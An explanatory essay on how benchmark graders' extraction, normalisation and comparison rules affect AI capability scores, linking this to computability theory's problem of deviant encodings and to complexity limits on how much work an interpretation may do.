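# How much of a measured AI capability is due to the grader

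## How a model's output becomes a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give an AI system to measure what it can do. The system responds to each task with text, code or a series of actions, and a grader turns those responses into a score, such as the percentage of tasks solved. The term "grader" covers everything between the system's raw output and its score, which is often a few lines of pattern-matching code but can also be a suite of software tests, a person with a marking scheme, or a second language model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses the term "automated evaluation" where no human directly judges whether each answer is correct, and describes such evaluations as increasingly central to how organisations compare models.

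The resulting score depends on both the system and the grader, though people tend to attribute it to the system alone. Working out how much each contributes requires examining the grader's components.

### From prompt to point

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) published GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school-level word problems for testing language models, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. In one problem, Mrs. Lim's cows gave 68 gallons of milk yesterday morning, 82 yesterday evening, and 18 fewer this morning than yesterday morning. She sold all but 24 gallons, at $3.50 a gallon, and the task is to find how much she earned. This morning's 50 gallons bring the total to 200, so she sold 176 and earned $616. The grader's reference answer, called the key, is 616.

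An evaluator first puts the problem in a prompt, usually with an instruction about the form of the answer. These instructions vary. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared the prompt templates in four software libraries for the same multiple-choice science test. Two require a last line with just the word "Answer" and a letter, another specifies the letter less strictly, and the fourth only includes an instruction to think step by step. Suppose the prompt for the milk problem requires a last line beginning with `ANSWER:`. The raw output is the model's whole response, which here is a few sentences of working followed by `ANSWER: $616.00`.

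The extractor is the part of the grader that picks the answer out of the output. *Standard Scorers*, from the UK AI Security Institute's manual for its evaluation software, Inspect, lists an extractor for this form, which takes what follows `ANSWER:`, and a more general one that searches for any pattern the evaluator supplies. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tried several rules on GSM8K, including one that takes the last number in the text. On this output, all three return 616.00, with or without the dollar sign. If the model had added a closing remark about the 176 gallons, the last-number rule would have returned 176. If the model had written "She earned 616 dollars" and stopped, the extractor that looks for `ANSWER:` would have returned nothing. Such an output is called a parse failure, and the grader needs a rule for handling it.

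The next step is normalisation, which reduces different ways of writing an answer to one form. Verma gives the example of `18`, `$18` and `18.0`, which a reader would treat as the same answer but a program that compares characters would treat as different. The numeric setting in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* strips currency signs, thousands separators and formatting marks, so that `6,160` and `6160` match. It keeps the percent sign, because 60% could mean 60 or 0.6. Units raise a similar difficulty, because a rule that drops trailing words will accept `616 gallons` as well as `616 dollars` when the right answer is in dollars.

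The comparator then checks the result against the key. If it compares text, `616.00` and `616` differ and the model gets no point; if it compares numbers, they agree. A sample configuration in lm-evaluation-harness' *custom metrics and filters*, part of the manual for an open-source evaluation library, converts both sides to numbers and returns 1 when they differ by no more than 0.01. It returns 0 otherwise, and also 0 when the conversion fails, so a right answer with a stray word still attached gets the same 0 as a wrong one. Looser comparators err in the other direction. Inspect includes one that looks for the key anywhere in the output, and it would accept an answer of `6160` as a match for 616, since the longer string contains the shorter. (It would reject `6,160`, thanks to the comma.)

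*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which a model surrounds its final answer with an explanation and the grader checks only the answer, not the explanation. Cobbe and colleagues noted the drawback that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning.

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) traces strict scoring rules to what it calls the Key Problem. People can express the same answer in many ways, and the best automatic tools for telling whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models, the same kind of system being evaluated. Evaluators can restrict answers to a form that a simple program can check, such as a multiple-choice option or a number, or they can pay people to read open-ended answers. For code, they can often run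 the program and test what it does.

The remaining option is a judge, a language model that grades outputs. It may use a reference answer or a rubric, a written list of criteria with points. A judge does much of what the extractor and comparator would do, but its grade must then be extracted from its own output. Inspect's built-in judge, for example, ends its output with a letter grade in a set format, and a search pattern extracts the letter.

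### What the number depends on

Each output earns a point or earns none, and the score is the average. Number the questions from 1 to *n*, and write *qᵢ* for a question, *kᵢ* for its key and *oᵢ* for the model's output. The grader is then a function *g* that takes these and returns 1 or 0, or something in between where it allows partial credit. The score is

*S* = (1/*n*) × [*g*(*q₁*, *k₁*, *o₁*) + *g*(*q₂*, *k₂*, *o₂*) + … + *g*(*qₙ*, *kₙ*, *oₙ*)]

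A leaderboard lists *S* next to a model's name, but *S* depends on the model only through its outputs. It also depends on the benchmark's questions and keys, and on *g*, which was chosen by whoever wrote the grader. If an evaluator grades the same stored outputs under another rule, *g′*, the score changes by the average of *g′* − *g* over the questions, even though the model hasn't changed. Changing only the extractor can change a score substantially.

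Evaluators also have to decide which questions count toward *n*. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* describes a run of four questions, with one right answer, one wrong answer, one crash in the scoring process and one judge's verdict that the software could not read. Inspect leaves out the two questions it could not score, so it reports an accuracy of 0.5, or one out of two. A grader that counted them as failures would report 0.25.

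A grader can withhold a point that the system earned or give one that it did not. False credit is a point given for something the system did not do. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) describes a question about whether an industrial part is defective, with the options Yes and No, to which a model replied "The object is a nail." When a reply named no option, the benchmark's grader chose the option whose spelling was closest to the reply. In this case it chose "Yes", which happened to be the correct answer, so the model got the point.

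Missed credit is a point that the grader withholds for something the system did. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), a test of how models handle nested sentences, one question asked what the doctor did, and the expected answer was "cross-examine the lawyer". A model answered "cross-examined", and the grading program gave it no credit. When the researchers checked the grades by hand, they judged the answer incomplete but substantially correct and changed the grade. A stricter examiner might have kept the original grade, so whether something counts as missed credit depends on what one thinks the question required.

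For graders that give only 1 or 0, simple bookkeeping connects these errors to the score. Let *A* be the share of questions on which the system really did the thing the score is about, *F* the share with false credit and *M* the share with missed credit. Then

*S* = *A* + *F* − *M*

The errors can therefore cancel. If a system solves 60 questions out of 100 and its grader wrongly gives ten points and wrongly withholds ten, the score is 60 percent, the same as a faultless grader would give. Fixing one kind of error can also cause more of the other. A grader that accepts only option letters would no longer award the point in the nail example, but it would also fail a model that correctly answered "No." in words. Hasan and Lwowski found replies of that kind too.

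### Ability, performance and format compliance

The term *A* in that equation is ambiguous, because "the thing the score is about" can be ability, performance or format compliance. Ability means the model can solve the task at all. Performance means it solves the task under the conditions of the test, with a particular prompt and a particular limit on output length. Format compliance means it gives the answer in the form the prompt asked for.

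Solving a problem and following the required answer format are different tasks, and a model can easily succeed at only one. A model that works out Mrs. Lim's earnings but writes "six hundred and sixteen dollars" in the middle of a paragraph has solved the problem and ignored the format. If it ends with `ANSWER: 500`, it has followed the format but given the wrong answer. A model that needs five lines of working may also fail because the software cuts it off after one, and that failure doesn't show whether it could have solved the problem.

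The distinction between ability and performance comes from linguistics. In 1965 Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the distinction with a student who cheats and passes without knowing the material and another who knows it but fails out of anxiety. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) extends the point to output formats. A base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, may be unable to reply in the format a test requires but still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to different continuations. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that if the distinction applies to language models at all, those probabilities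 are the natural place to look for competence. They may well be better evidence in such cases, but they still need a grader, because somebody has to choose which continuations to compare and how to turn the comparison into a score.

Biderman and colleagues report that GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model, did about as well as random guessing on a set of school science questions when the prompt presented lettered options, and much better under another format. When they read its outputs, they found that it was not following the task and the answer format. They say that if the lettered style had been the field's standard from the start, researchers could plausibly have decided that the model's training data was worthless and wasted a lot of labour and computing time looking for the fault in the wrong place.

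An evaluator has reason to change the prompt until the model does its best if the claim is about the model's ability, but not if it is about performance under fixed conditions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science makes a related distinction in its guide: evaluators should grade all models by the same criteria, but how strictly they standardise the prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn.

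Sometimes an evaluation needs to measure format compliance, because a missing bracket can cause a failure when a model's output goes straight into another program. NVIDIA's evaluation software includes a scorer that checks an output against a JSON schema, a formal description of the fields that structured data must contain. A forgiving extractor that repaired the bracket would give false credit in this case, although the same leniency would prevent missed credit in the milk problem.

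Most benchmarks fall between these cases, and their makers disagree about how to score an answer that the extractor cannot find. UK AISI's extractors count it as incorrect and record that the format was at fault. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) also counts it as incorrect, because a missing answer partly reflects how well a model follows instructions in the language of the test. That reasoning is valid but incomplete, since an extractor can also miss answers that are present in the response. When the researchers improved their extractor for Korean, one model's failures fell from nearly all its Korean responses to a small minority.

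*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) instead sends unreadable multiple-choice answers to a judge, excludes any that the judge cannot resolve, and reports how many it excluded. This keeps a model from losing points over punctuation, but it can inflate the score of a model that gives no clear answer to hard questions. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) calculates two scores from the same outputs, a strict one that requires the letter inside a special tag and a soft one that also accepts several looser forms. This seems better for an evaluator who cares about both knowledge and format, because the gap between the scores gives some idea of how many points were lost over format.

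A grader's decoding conventions are its rules for reading a model's output as an answer. The grader applies them once the output is complete. In most writing about language models, "decoding" instead means the procedure that selects tokens, the fragments of words that make up a model's text, from the model's probabilities.

Computability theory, the mathematical study of what mechanical procedures can and cannot calculate, faced a similar problem. It had to exclude deviant encodings, which are ways of reading symbols that do the computing themselves and so make a simple machine appear to compute a function that no machine can. Can evaluators similarly restrict graders, so that a grader never supplies the answer but still accepts `$616.00` as 616?

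## What computability theory requires of an encoding

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) sets out what computability theory means by a mechanical procedure, or effective method. Such a method consists of finitely many exact instructions and delivers its result after finitely many steps, and a person with pencil and paper could carry it out without any insight or ingenuity. In 1936 Alan Turing replaced this informal idea with an exact one. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that moves along a tape of squares, reading and writing symbols according to a finite table of instructions. The Church-Turing thesis holds that such a machine can carry out every effective method. (Alonzo Church reached an equivalent definition independently.)

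The best-known task that no Turing machine can do is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program, whether it will eventually stop. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) points out that Turing's proofs concerned closely related problems, such as whether a program will ever print a particular symbol, and that one problem translates easily into the other. Logicians call a set of numbers decidable if some machine can tell, for every number, whether it belongs to the set. If every program has a code number, the set of codes of halting programs is undecidable.

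That is a claim about numbers, but a Turing machine never handles a number.

### Strings and the numbers they name

A Turing machine turns strings of symbols into other strings. To say that it computes a function on numbers, we have to specify which string stands for which number. Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, gives the example of a machine that doubles the number of strokes on its tape. If *n* strokes stand for the number *n*, the machine computes 2*n*. Another common convention uses *n* + 1 strokes for *n*, so that zero has a visible symbol. Under that convention, the same machine computes 2*n* + 1. Under a third, which uses the extra stroke for inputs but not for outputs, it computes 2*n* + 2.

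Call a mapping from strings to numbers a notation, and write *d*(*s*) for the number that the string *s* names. Suppose a machine turns each string *s* into a string *φ*(*s*). It computes the function *f* relative to the notation *d* if, for every *s*,

*f*(*d*(*s*)) = *d*(*φ*(*s*))

People usually leave *d* out and say that the machine computes *f*. This is harmless with the three conventions above, because the same functions are computable under all of them. Other notations can change which functions are computable, so leaving *d* out can mislead.

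### Deciding an undecidable set by checking parity

Suppose someone who wants a machine to recognise prime numbers can choose the notation. They list the primes in ascending order, and all the other numbers separately. They then use strings with an even number of strokes to name the primes in turn, and strings with an odd number to name the rest.

| Strokes on the tape | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
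|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number named | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 |

The machine only has to check whether the number of strokes is even. If it is, the machine writes three strokes, which name 1, for yes. Otherwise it writes one stroke, which names 0, for no. Given twenty strokes, which name 31, it correctly answers yes. But the machine contains no test for primes. Whoever drew up the notation had already determined that 31 is prime when they put it on the first list.

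Rescorla's construction does the same with an undecidable set. Let *X* be a set of numbers with infinitely many members and infinitely many non-members. List the members in ascending order as *x₀*, *x₁*, *x₂* and so on, and the non-members as *y₀*, *y₁*, *y₂* and so on. In the notation *d_X*, a string of 2*k* strokes names *x_k* and a string of 2*k* + 1 strokes names *y_k*. The parity-checking machine now decides *X*, with no change except to the two strings it writes for yes and no.

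In his example, *X* contains the code numbers of all the sentences that follow from the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If the axioms are consistent, no machine can decide *X* under the usual notations, but under *d_X* a machine can do it by telling odd from even. Nobody could write out the two lists by following rules, but they exist as mathematical objects, so a definition that allows any mapping has to allow this one.

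*Deviant Encodings* (Copeland and Proudfoot, 2003) describes several related techniques by which a Turing machine solves the halting problem because of how its input or output is encoded. A simple version of each kind is easy to construct. In the input version, every program is written with an extra symbol at the end, 1 if the program halts and 0 if it doesn't, and the machine copies out that symbol. In the output version, the machine returns the program unchanged, and the output means "yes" if it is a program that halts. The person who prepares the input or reads the output has to solve the halting problem instead of the machine.

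The output trick works for any function *f*. The machine copies its input, and the reader takes a string that names *n* as an input to name *f*(*n*) as an output. Rescorla rules this out by considering only uniform notations, in which a string names the same number as an input and as an output. The parity construction is harder to dismiss because it uses a uniform notation that also gives every number exactly one name.

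Turing's own argument for his thesis doesn't exclude it either. He described a human calculator who can take in only so many symbols at once, has only finitely many states of mind, and can shift attention only a bounded distance at each step. A person working in *d_X* can respect these limits, because they concern how the person handles symbols, not what the symbols mean. Rescorla concludes that Turing's argument settles which functions on strings are computable, but needs something more to settle which functions on numbers are.

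### Computable in every notation

One could call a function computable only if it is computable in every notation, so that the result would not depend on the choice of notation. In 1982 the philosopher Stewart Shapiro showed that few functions would qualify. Kalociński and Wrocławski (2022) state his theorem in *Generalization of Shapiro's theorem to higher arities and noninjective notations*. It concerns notations that give each number exactly one name. Among functions that take a single number and return a value for every number, the only ones computable in all such notations are the almost constant functions, which return the same number for all but finitely many inputs, and the almost identity functions, which return the input unchanged with finitely many exceptions. The only sets decidable in all such notations are the finite ones and those that leave out only finitely many numbers.

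The even numbers, for example, are undecidable in some notations. One such notation uses an undecidable set of strings, with infinitely many strings in it and infinitely many outside. Strings in the set name the even numbers, and strings outside it name the odd numbers. A machine that recognised even numbers in this notation would decide the undecidable set, so no such machine exists. This reverses the parity trick by making an easy set hard. Finite sets remain decidable because a program can contain the names of all their members.

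Neither *n* + 1 nor 2*n* is almost constant or almost identity. So there are notations in which no machine can add one, and others in which no machine can double a number. Some notations therefore also make addition or multiplication uncomputable, since a machine that could add any two numbers could add one, and a machine that could multiply any two could double.

Kalociński and Wrocławski found that slightly more functions are computable in every one-to-one notation when functions can take several numbers. For example, the function that returns 0 if either of its two inputs is 0, and 1 otherwise, is computable in every such notation because the machine only has to recognise the string for 0. If numbers may have more than one name, this function is no longer computable in every notation. The only functions that are computable in every notation are then constant functions, functions that return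 one of their inputs unchanged, and the empty function, which has no values.

Too many functions count as computable if they need to be computable in only one notation, and almost none do if they must be computable in every notation. Logicians therefore need a way to say which notations are acceptable.

### Computable successor

Shapiro proposed that a notation is acceptable if the successor function, which takes *n* to *n* + 1, is computable in it, meaning that some machine can turn the name of any number into the name of the next. Shapiro, Snyder and Samuels (2022), in *Computability, Notation, and de re Knowledge of Numbers*, point out that strokes, binary, decimals and Roman numerals all meet this condition.

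The parity notation for an undecidable *X* fails because no machine can compute the successor function in it. Suppose a machine could turn the *d_X* name of any number into the *d_X* name of the next. To find out whether an ordinary number *k* belongs to *X*, we could start with the string that names 0, which the program can contain, and run the machine *k* times to get the string that names *k*. We could then count its strokes, since an even number means *k* is in *X* and an odd number means it isn't. Every step is mechanical, so this procedure would decide *X*. But *X* is undecidable, so the successor machine cannot exist.

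To count upward from 2 in the table of primes, such a machine would have to go from no strokes to two, then to five, then to four, then to seven. The sequence depends on which numbers are prime, and a machine can follow it only by working that out.

A machine can work out which numbers are prime, so the notation in the table is acceptable by Shapiro's criterion, even though it leaves the main machine only a parity check to do. The criterion prevents a notation from making an uncomputable function look computable, but still allows computable work to be moved from the machine into the notation. Preventing that would take a further limit, such as one on the time or memory needed to read the notation.

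Counting up from 0 also shows that whatever is computable in one acceptable one-to-one notation is computable in all the others. A machine can write a number by starting from 0 and applying the successor function that many times, and it can read a name by counting up until that name appears. It can therefore translate any such notation into strokes and back, and so translate between any two of them.

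A weaker requirement is the ability to tell which of two names stands for the larger number. *Relatively Acceptable Notation* (Bazhenov and Kalociński, 2022) shows that this is not equivalent to having a computable successor, contrary to a hint it finds in the work of the philosopher Paul Benacerraf.

In the following notation, a machine can compare any two numbers but cannot always find the next one. The strings with an even number of strokes are listed in order of length, and the string of 2*n* strokes is paired with program number *n*. A machine then runs all the programs in parallel. Each time one halts, the machine inserts the shortest unused string with an odd number of strokes right after that program's even string. Each string names the number given by its place in the resulting order. A machine can compare any two strings by rerunning the programs until it finds where each odd string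 went. But to find the string right after 2*n* strokes, it would have to determine whether program *n* ever halts.

### Reading a notation, and the charge of circularity

Rescorla agrees that requiring successor to be computable excludes *d_X*, but he thinks this misses the reason for excluding it. He instead requires the mapping from strings to numbers to be computable, so that a mechanical procedure can find which number any string names. A person given twenty strokes in *d_X* has no such procedure, so anything they do with the strokes is manipulating symbols rather than calculating with numbers.

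For one-to-one notations the two requirements accept exactly the same cases, but they come apart when numbers have several names. Rescorla's counterexample uses an undecidable set *Y* that contains 0. List its members in ascending order as *y₀*, *y₁*, *y₂* and so on, with *y₀* = 0, and arrange numbers in rows:

- *y₀*
- *y₁*, *y₀* + 1
- *y₂*, *y₁* + 1, *y₀* + 2
- *y₃*, *y₂* + 1, *y₁* + 2, *y₀* + 3

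The strings, from shortest to longest, name these entries in reading order. A machine can add one by moving down a row and one place to the right, without identifying any entry, so successor is computable. But no machine can compute which number each string names, because the first entries of the rows list *Y* in ascending order, and a machine that could produce that list could decide *Y*. Rescorla notes that also requiring a mechanical way to tell whether two strings name the same number rules out such notations.

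Being able to read names isn't always sufficient either. Suppose each program's name ends with an extra symbol that shows whether the program halts. Anyone can tell which program a string names by ignoring the last symbol, but no mechanical procedure can write the name of a given program or check that a string is a correct name. Shapiro's informal criterion from 1982, as Shapiro and colleagues recall it, was that a person should be able both to write down a number they have in mind and to read a number that somebody else has written. His formal definition also requires that a machine can recognise which strings are names, and names with the halting symbol don't meet that requirement.

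Requiring a computable mapping looks circular. If a function on numbers is computable when a Turing machine computes it in a computable notation, the definition uses the idea it was supposed to explain. Rescorla accepts the circularity and argues that the alternatives are no better as accounts of what "computable" means. A definition that fixes one notation, such as strokes, picks out the right functions, but it doesn't describe what calculating in strokes has in common with the calculations people have done in Roman numerals, decimals and the Babylonians' base 60.

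An alternative is to require that a machine can translate the notation into strokes. This also picks out the right functions, but nothing so far explains why the standard should be translation into strokes rather than into *d_X*. The natural answer is that people can read strokes, which brings back the idea of a computable mapping. The structure of the strokes can't justify the choice either, because the strings of *d_X*, taken in a different order, also form a sequence with the same structure as the numbers.

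Copeland and Proudfoot (2010), in *Deviant encodings and Turing's analysis of computability*, defended Turing against the charge. They proposed what they call Turing's Notational Thesis, that a human calculator using only strokes can do the equivalent of any numerical calculation a human can do. If that is right, a definition of computability can use strokes alone without losing anything, and it doesn't need to specify which other notations are computable.

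In a 2012 reply that Shapiro and colleagues quote, Rescorla objected that strokes are a poor medium for calculation, since anyone who met a large number in strokes would first translate it into something more legible. (Writing out 52⁴ would take 7,311,616 strokes.) He added that a person might know strokes but not Roman numerals, and that someone who knew both could rationally believe that a function is computable in one notation and doubt that it is computable in the other.

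Shapiro and colleagues grant these observations but don't think they make computability depend on notation. The theory has always ignored limits of time and storage. It counts the Ackermann function as computable, even though the universe doesn't contain enough material to write down its value for the inputs 5 and 5. A calculator without such limits can read a number directly from a row of strokes by counting them. Shapiro and colleagues borrow Saul Kripke's term "buck-stopper" for a name that leaves no question about which number it refers to. They also argue that counting things, ranking them and doing arithmetic all depend on passing from one number to the next, which gives a reason beyond convenience for using computable successor as the criterion.

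I think less hangs on this dispute than the word "circular" suggests.

Rescorla accepts the Church-Turing thesis and says that his argument doesn't affect the mathematics of computability. The successor criterion only requires a machine that turns strings into strings, which Turing's analysis already covers, so anyone who only needs to know which notations to exclude can use the criterion without circular reasoning. Rescorla's objection is stronger against the ambitious claim that Turing explained what it is to calculate with numbers, since that would require explaining how people understand numerals as well as how they manipulate them.

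### Notations that people can use

Shapiro and colleagues also oppose Brauer, a philosopher who accepts that computability depends on notation. For Brauer, a notation for some kind of object is acceptable if people can use it to do what they usually do with those objects. People count with numbers, and counting requires being able to produce the next numeral, so *d_X* fails for much the same reason as before.

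The use criterion has the advantage of covering things that don't come in a sequence. A notation for logical formulas, for example, must let people draw inferences in it. An encoding of programs that gives halting programs even code numbers and all others odd ones makes the halting problem trivial, but it is useless for programming, because anyone who changed a line would have to know whether the new version halts before they could write down its code.

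A drawback of Brauer's criterion is that it makes the boundary between computable and uncomputable depend on human interests and abilities. Brauer accepts this, while Shapiro and his colleagues prefer the standard practice of treating the boundary as fixed and faulting the notation. Brauer's criterion is also vaguer than theirs, since people can disagree about which activities are the usual ones. For whole numbers, requiring the successor function to be computable seems the better test because it gives a definite answer. But this test has no obvious counterpart for real numbers, where some functions that should be computable are not computable in a familiar notation.

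### When a notation hides a computation

A real number such as 1/3 or π has an infinite decimal expansion. A machine that calculates with such numbers has to read the input digits one at a time and write the answer's digits one at a time, without changing any it has already written. Suppose its task is to multiply by 3, and the input begins 0.333. If the 3s go on forever, the answer is 1, and both 0.999… and 1.000… are correct ways to write it.

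*Admissibly Represented Spaces and Qcb-Spaces* (2020) gives the standard proof that no machine can multiply infinite decimals by 3, an observation it credits to Turing. Given the input 0.333…, the machine must write its first digit after reading only finitely many 3s. If it writes 0, the next digit it reads might be a 4, and three times 0.33…34 is greater than 1. If it writes 1, the next digit might be a 2, and three times 0.33…32 is less than 1. Waiting for more digits doesn't help, because each further 3 leaves both possibilities open.

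Doubling, by contrast, is computable on decimals. Twice a number between 0 and 1 reaches 1 exactly when the number reaches 0.5, so the machine can choose safely after reading the first decimal digit. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) points out that binary has the same problem with multiplication by 3. In base 3, multiplying by 3 only shifts the digits, but doubling fails at 0.111…, so changing the base only changes which multiplication fails.

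Addition fails as well. Shapiro and colleagues give the example of two numbers that begin 0.333 and 2.666, whose sum might start with a 2 or a 3 depending on digits arbitrarily far along. At school people avoid this by adding from the right, but an infinite decimal has no right-hand end. *Rethinking real numbers as infinite decimals* (2021) proves that neither addition nor multiplication is computable on infinite decimals. It also proves that both are computable on the p-adic numbers, a number system whose digits run endlessly to the left, so that carries move toward digits the machine hasn't written yet.

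In 1936, Turing defined the computable numbers as those whose decimals a machine can write out. According to *Computability and analysis* (2012), he discussed a slight problem with this definition in a correction published in 1937, and gave a second representation. The change affects whether one machine can carry out an operation on every number it might receive, but not which individual numbers are computable. If a number's decimal terminates, some machine can write it out, and if it doesn't, close enough approximations eventually settle every digit.

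In the fractional part of Turing's second representation, the symbol in place *r* either adds or subtracts (2/3)*ʳ*, so the total can be anything between −2 and 2. If the first symbol is a plus, the total is between −2/3 and 2, and if it is a minus, between −2 and 2/3. Because these ranges overlap, a machine that can't yet tell which side of 0 the answer is on can write either symbol and compensate with later ones. With ordinary binary digits, the corresponding ranges meet only at a single point, and a machine whose answer seems to be approaching that point can't choose a digit. *Computability and analysis* traces the use of overlapping intervals to the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer.

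Later notations achieve the same overlap with extra digits. *Affine functions and series with co-inductive real numbers* adds a third digit to binary. The usual two digits stand for the intervals from 0 to 1/2 and from 1/2 to 1, and the new one for the interval from 1/4 to 3/4. A machine adding 1/3 and 1/6, which make exactly 1/2, can never safely write either of the usual digits first, but it can soon write the new one. *Exact Real Search* (2024) uses signed digits, which may be negative. In decimal, these let the machine that multiplies by 3 write 1.00 after reading a few 3s and correct this later with a negative digit if necessary. If the input turns out to be 0.332, the machine can write the answer, 0.996, as 1.00 followed by the digit −4.

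The extra digits give every number many names, and no machine can always determine whether two infinite names refer to the same number. So requiring a mechanical test for sameness, as we could for whole numbers, would exclude the notations that make arithmetic on the real numbers possible.

Computable analysis, the study of computation with real numbers and similar objects, uses a condition called admissibility instead. A finite part of a name must locate the object approximately, and a longer part more closely. It must also be possible to convert names from any other representation with this property, using only a finite part of the old name to produce each finite part of the new one. Signed digits meet both requirements, but decimals meet only the first. A machine can begin a decimal with 0 only if the number is at most 1, and when its input is a series of approximations closing in on 1,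 there may be no finite part of the input that establishes this.

Brauer thinks the role of notation in real-number computation supports letting practical concerns into the theory. But the choice of notation is less a matter of convenience than this suggests, because admissibility restricts it. Admissibility still depends on first deciding what counts as a good approximation.

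## Limits on the computation done by an interpretation

Shapiro's criterion stops a notation from making an uncomputable function look computable. It does not protect a benchmark, because a benchmark has finitely many questions, and a program can compute any function on a finite set by looking up each answer in a table. Even the halting problem is computable for any hundred particular programs, because some table of a hundred yes-or-no answers is correct, whether or not anyone knows which.

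Suppose a model answers 17 to every problem in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and the grader adds a number from a table to each answer before comparing it with the key. For the problem about Mrs. Lim's milk, the table contains 599, so the model's answer becomes 616, which is correct. With a suitable entry for every other problem, the model scores 100 percent. This grader runs almost instantly, and its table for all 8,500 or so problems would be smaller than a digital photograph.

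Ordinary limits on time and memory wouldn't exclude an interpretation that looks up answers in a table. The problem is the information in the table, since whoever filled it in had to know the answers. A rule that removes dollar signs, by contrast, contains no information about any particular question.

Time and memory matter more when there are too many questions to list. A grader can't store a good move for every chess position, so if it supplied the moves itself, it would have to compute them. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives an example of a problem that is computable but not feasible. A program can check whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most 1,000 binary symbols by trying every possibility, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, and the universe would decay into black holes and radiation before the program finished.

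Computational complexity theory studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the length *n* of the input. Theorists usually call a method efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial, such as *n*², and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. The multiplication method taught in school takes about *n*² steps for two *n*-digit numbers. Complexity theory provides a way to limit how much work an interpretation does, which computability theory doesn't.

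### The waterfall argument

Philosophers encountered the problem of overpowered interpretations when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. An early answer was that the object must go through a sequence of states that corresponds to the computation's sequence of states. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this condition is far too easy to satisfy.

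Aaronson illustrates the argument with a waterfall. The waterfall has many possible starting states, and if the laws of physics are reversible, each leads to a different final state. Someone could label each starting state with a different chess position, and label the final state it leads to with the same position and a good move in it. Under these labels, the waterfall receives a position and returns a good move. Other labels would make it factor numbers or simulate a different waterfall. Searle concluded that computation in this sense has no psychological relevance, because everything computes under some description.

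Aaronson replies that using the waterfall to play chess would require one program to turn a chess position into a starting state of the waterfall, and another to turn the final state into a move. He thinks those programs would almost certainly have to solve the chess problem themselves, for any reasonable way of describing the states. He conjectures that for every chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that needs similar time and memory.

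If a weak program consults a good chess computer, it would play much worse without the computer, or need far more time to play as well. The removal test applies the same idea to a grader. Evaluators take away the model's output and measure how much of the score remains.

Aaronson requires a "reasonable" description of the waterfall's states, which may seem to assume his conclusion. He answers that every statement of a computational problem assumes something about how the input and output are written. If numbers were given as lists of their prime factors, factoring would only require copying the input, but nobody would regard that as a discovery about factoring. And if describing a waterfall's state required solving a chess problem, calling the task waterfall simulation would be misleading.

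His conjecture is still unproven, since a proof would require a detailed account of the physics of waterfalls. It also depends on what counts as "similar" time and memory. This vagueness matters little for graders, because a grader can do part of the computation, and an evaluator wants to know how much.

### Why the interpreter should be weaker than the task

The removal test can go wrong when the interpreter is strong. If one strong chess program consults another, removing either changes little, even if both were working properly, so the test gives no evidence about which one produced the good play.

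Complexity theorists ran into this difficulty when defining the hardest problems of a given kind. They call a problem NP-complete if its solutions are quick to check, as with a finished jigsaw, and if a solver for it would let an efficient program solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. This definition turned out to be very useful because thousands of problems from physics, biology and industry meet it.

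This definition of a hardest problem fails for the class P, which contains the problems that an efficient program can solve unaided. The program that consults the solver is allowed enough computation to solve any problem in P itself, so it can ignore the solver. Every problem in P would then count as a hardest one, including the problem of telling whether a number is even.

The usual remedy is to weaken the program that consults the solver. One popular definition limits its working memory to a fixed multiple of log *n* bits for an input of length *n*, so a million-bit input allows a fixed multiple of about twenty bits. The program can keep track of its place in the input but can't hold a copy of the input in memory. Theorists strongly believe that such a program can't solve every problem in P by itself, so when it solves a hard one with help, the solver must have contributed something.

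Aaronson concludes from this that anyone who claims a waterfall's computation is equivalent to playing chess should have to show it with a translation too weak to solve either problem, because otherwise the claim is empty.

The same lesson applies to graders. A few lines of pattern matching can't solve a word problem, so if they return 616 without access to the answer key, the arithmetic was done before grading. A language model used as a judge may well be able to solve the problem, so it could fill in a step that the output left out.

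Wolpert, in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems* (2000), had the same worry about physical computers. He asked whether a computer can predict the future faster than it arrives, and wanted to stop anyone from hiding part of the "computational load" in the mappings that turn physical states into inputs and outputs. He imagines a second computer and requires that one can put to each computer any yes-or-no question about the other's output, with no third computer translating between them. This keeps people from rigging an output in favour of one particular question, but doesn't limit the mappings' time or memory. Wolpert proved that the requirement is too strict for any two computers to meet for every finite set of such questions.

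Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, suggest requiring that the mappings that encode a system's input and decode its output each take polynomial time. They observe that researchers very often assume these mappings hide no serious computation, but almost never say so. In the extreme case of hidden computation, the encoded input already contains the final result, and the physical system only has to preserve it. The polynomial limit is also what people need in practice to prepare and read a system in a reasonable time.

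Limiting the encoding to polynomial time works well for problems harder than P. For a problem in P, that limit is too loose, because the encoding could solve the whole problem itself. Theorists weakened their reductions for the same reason.

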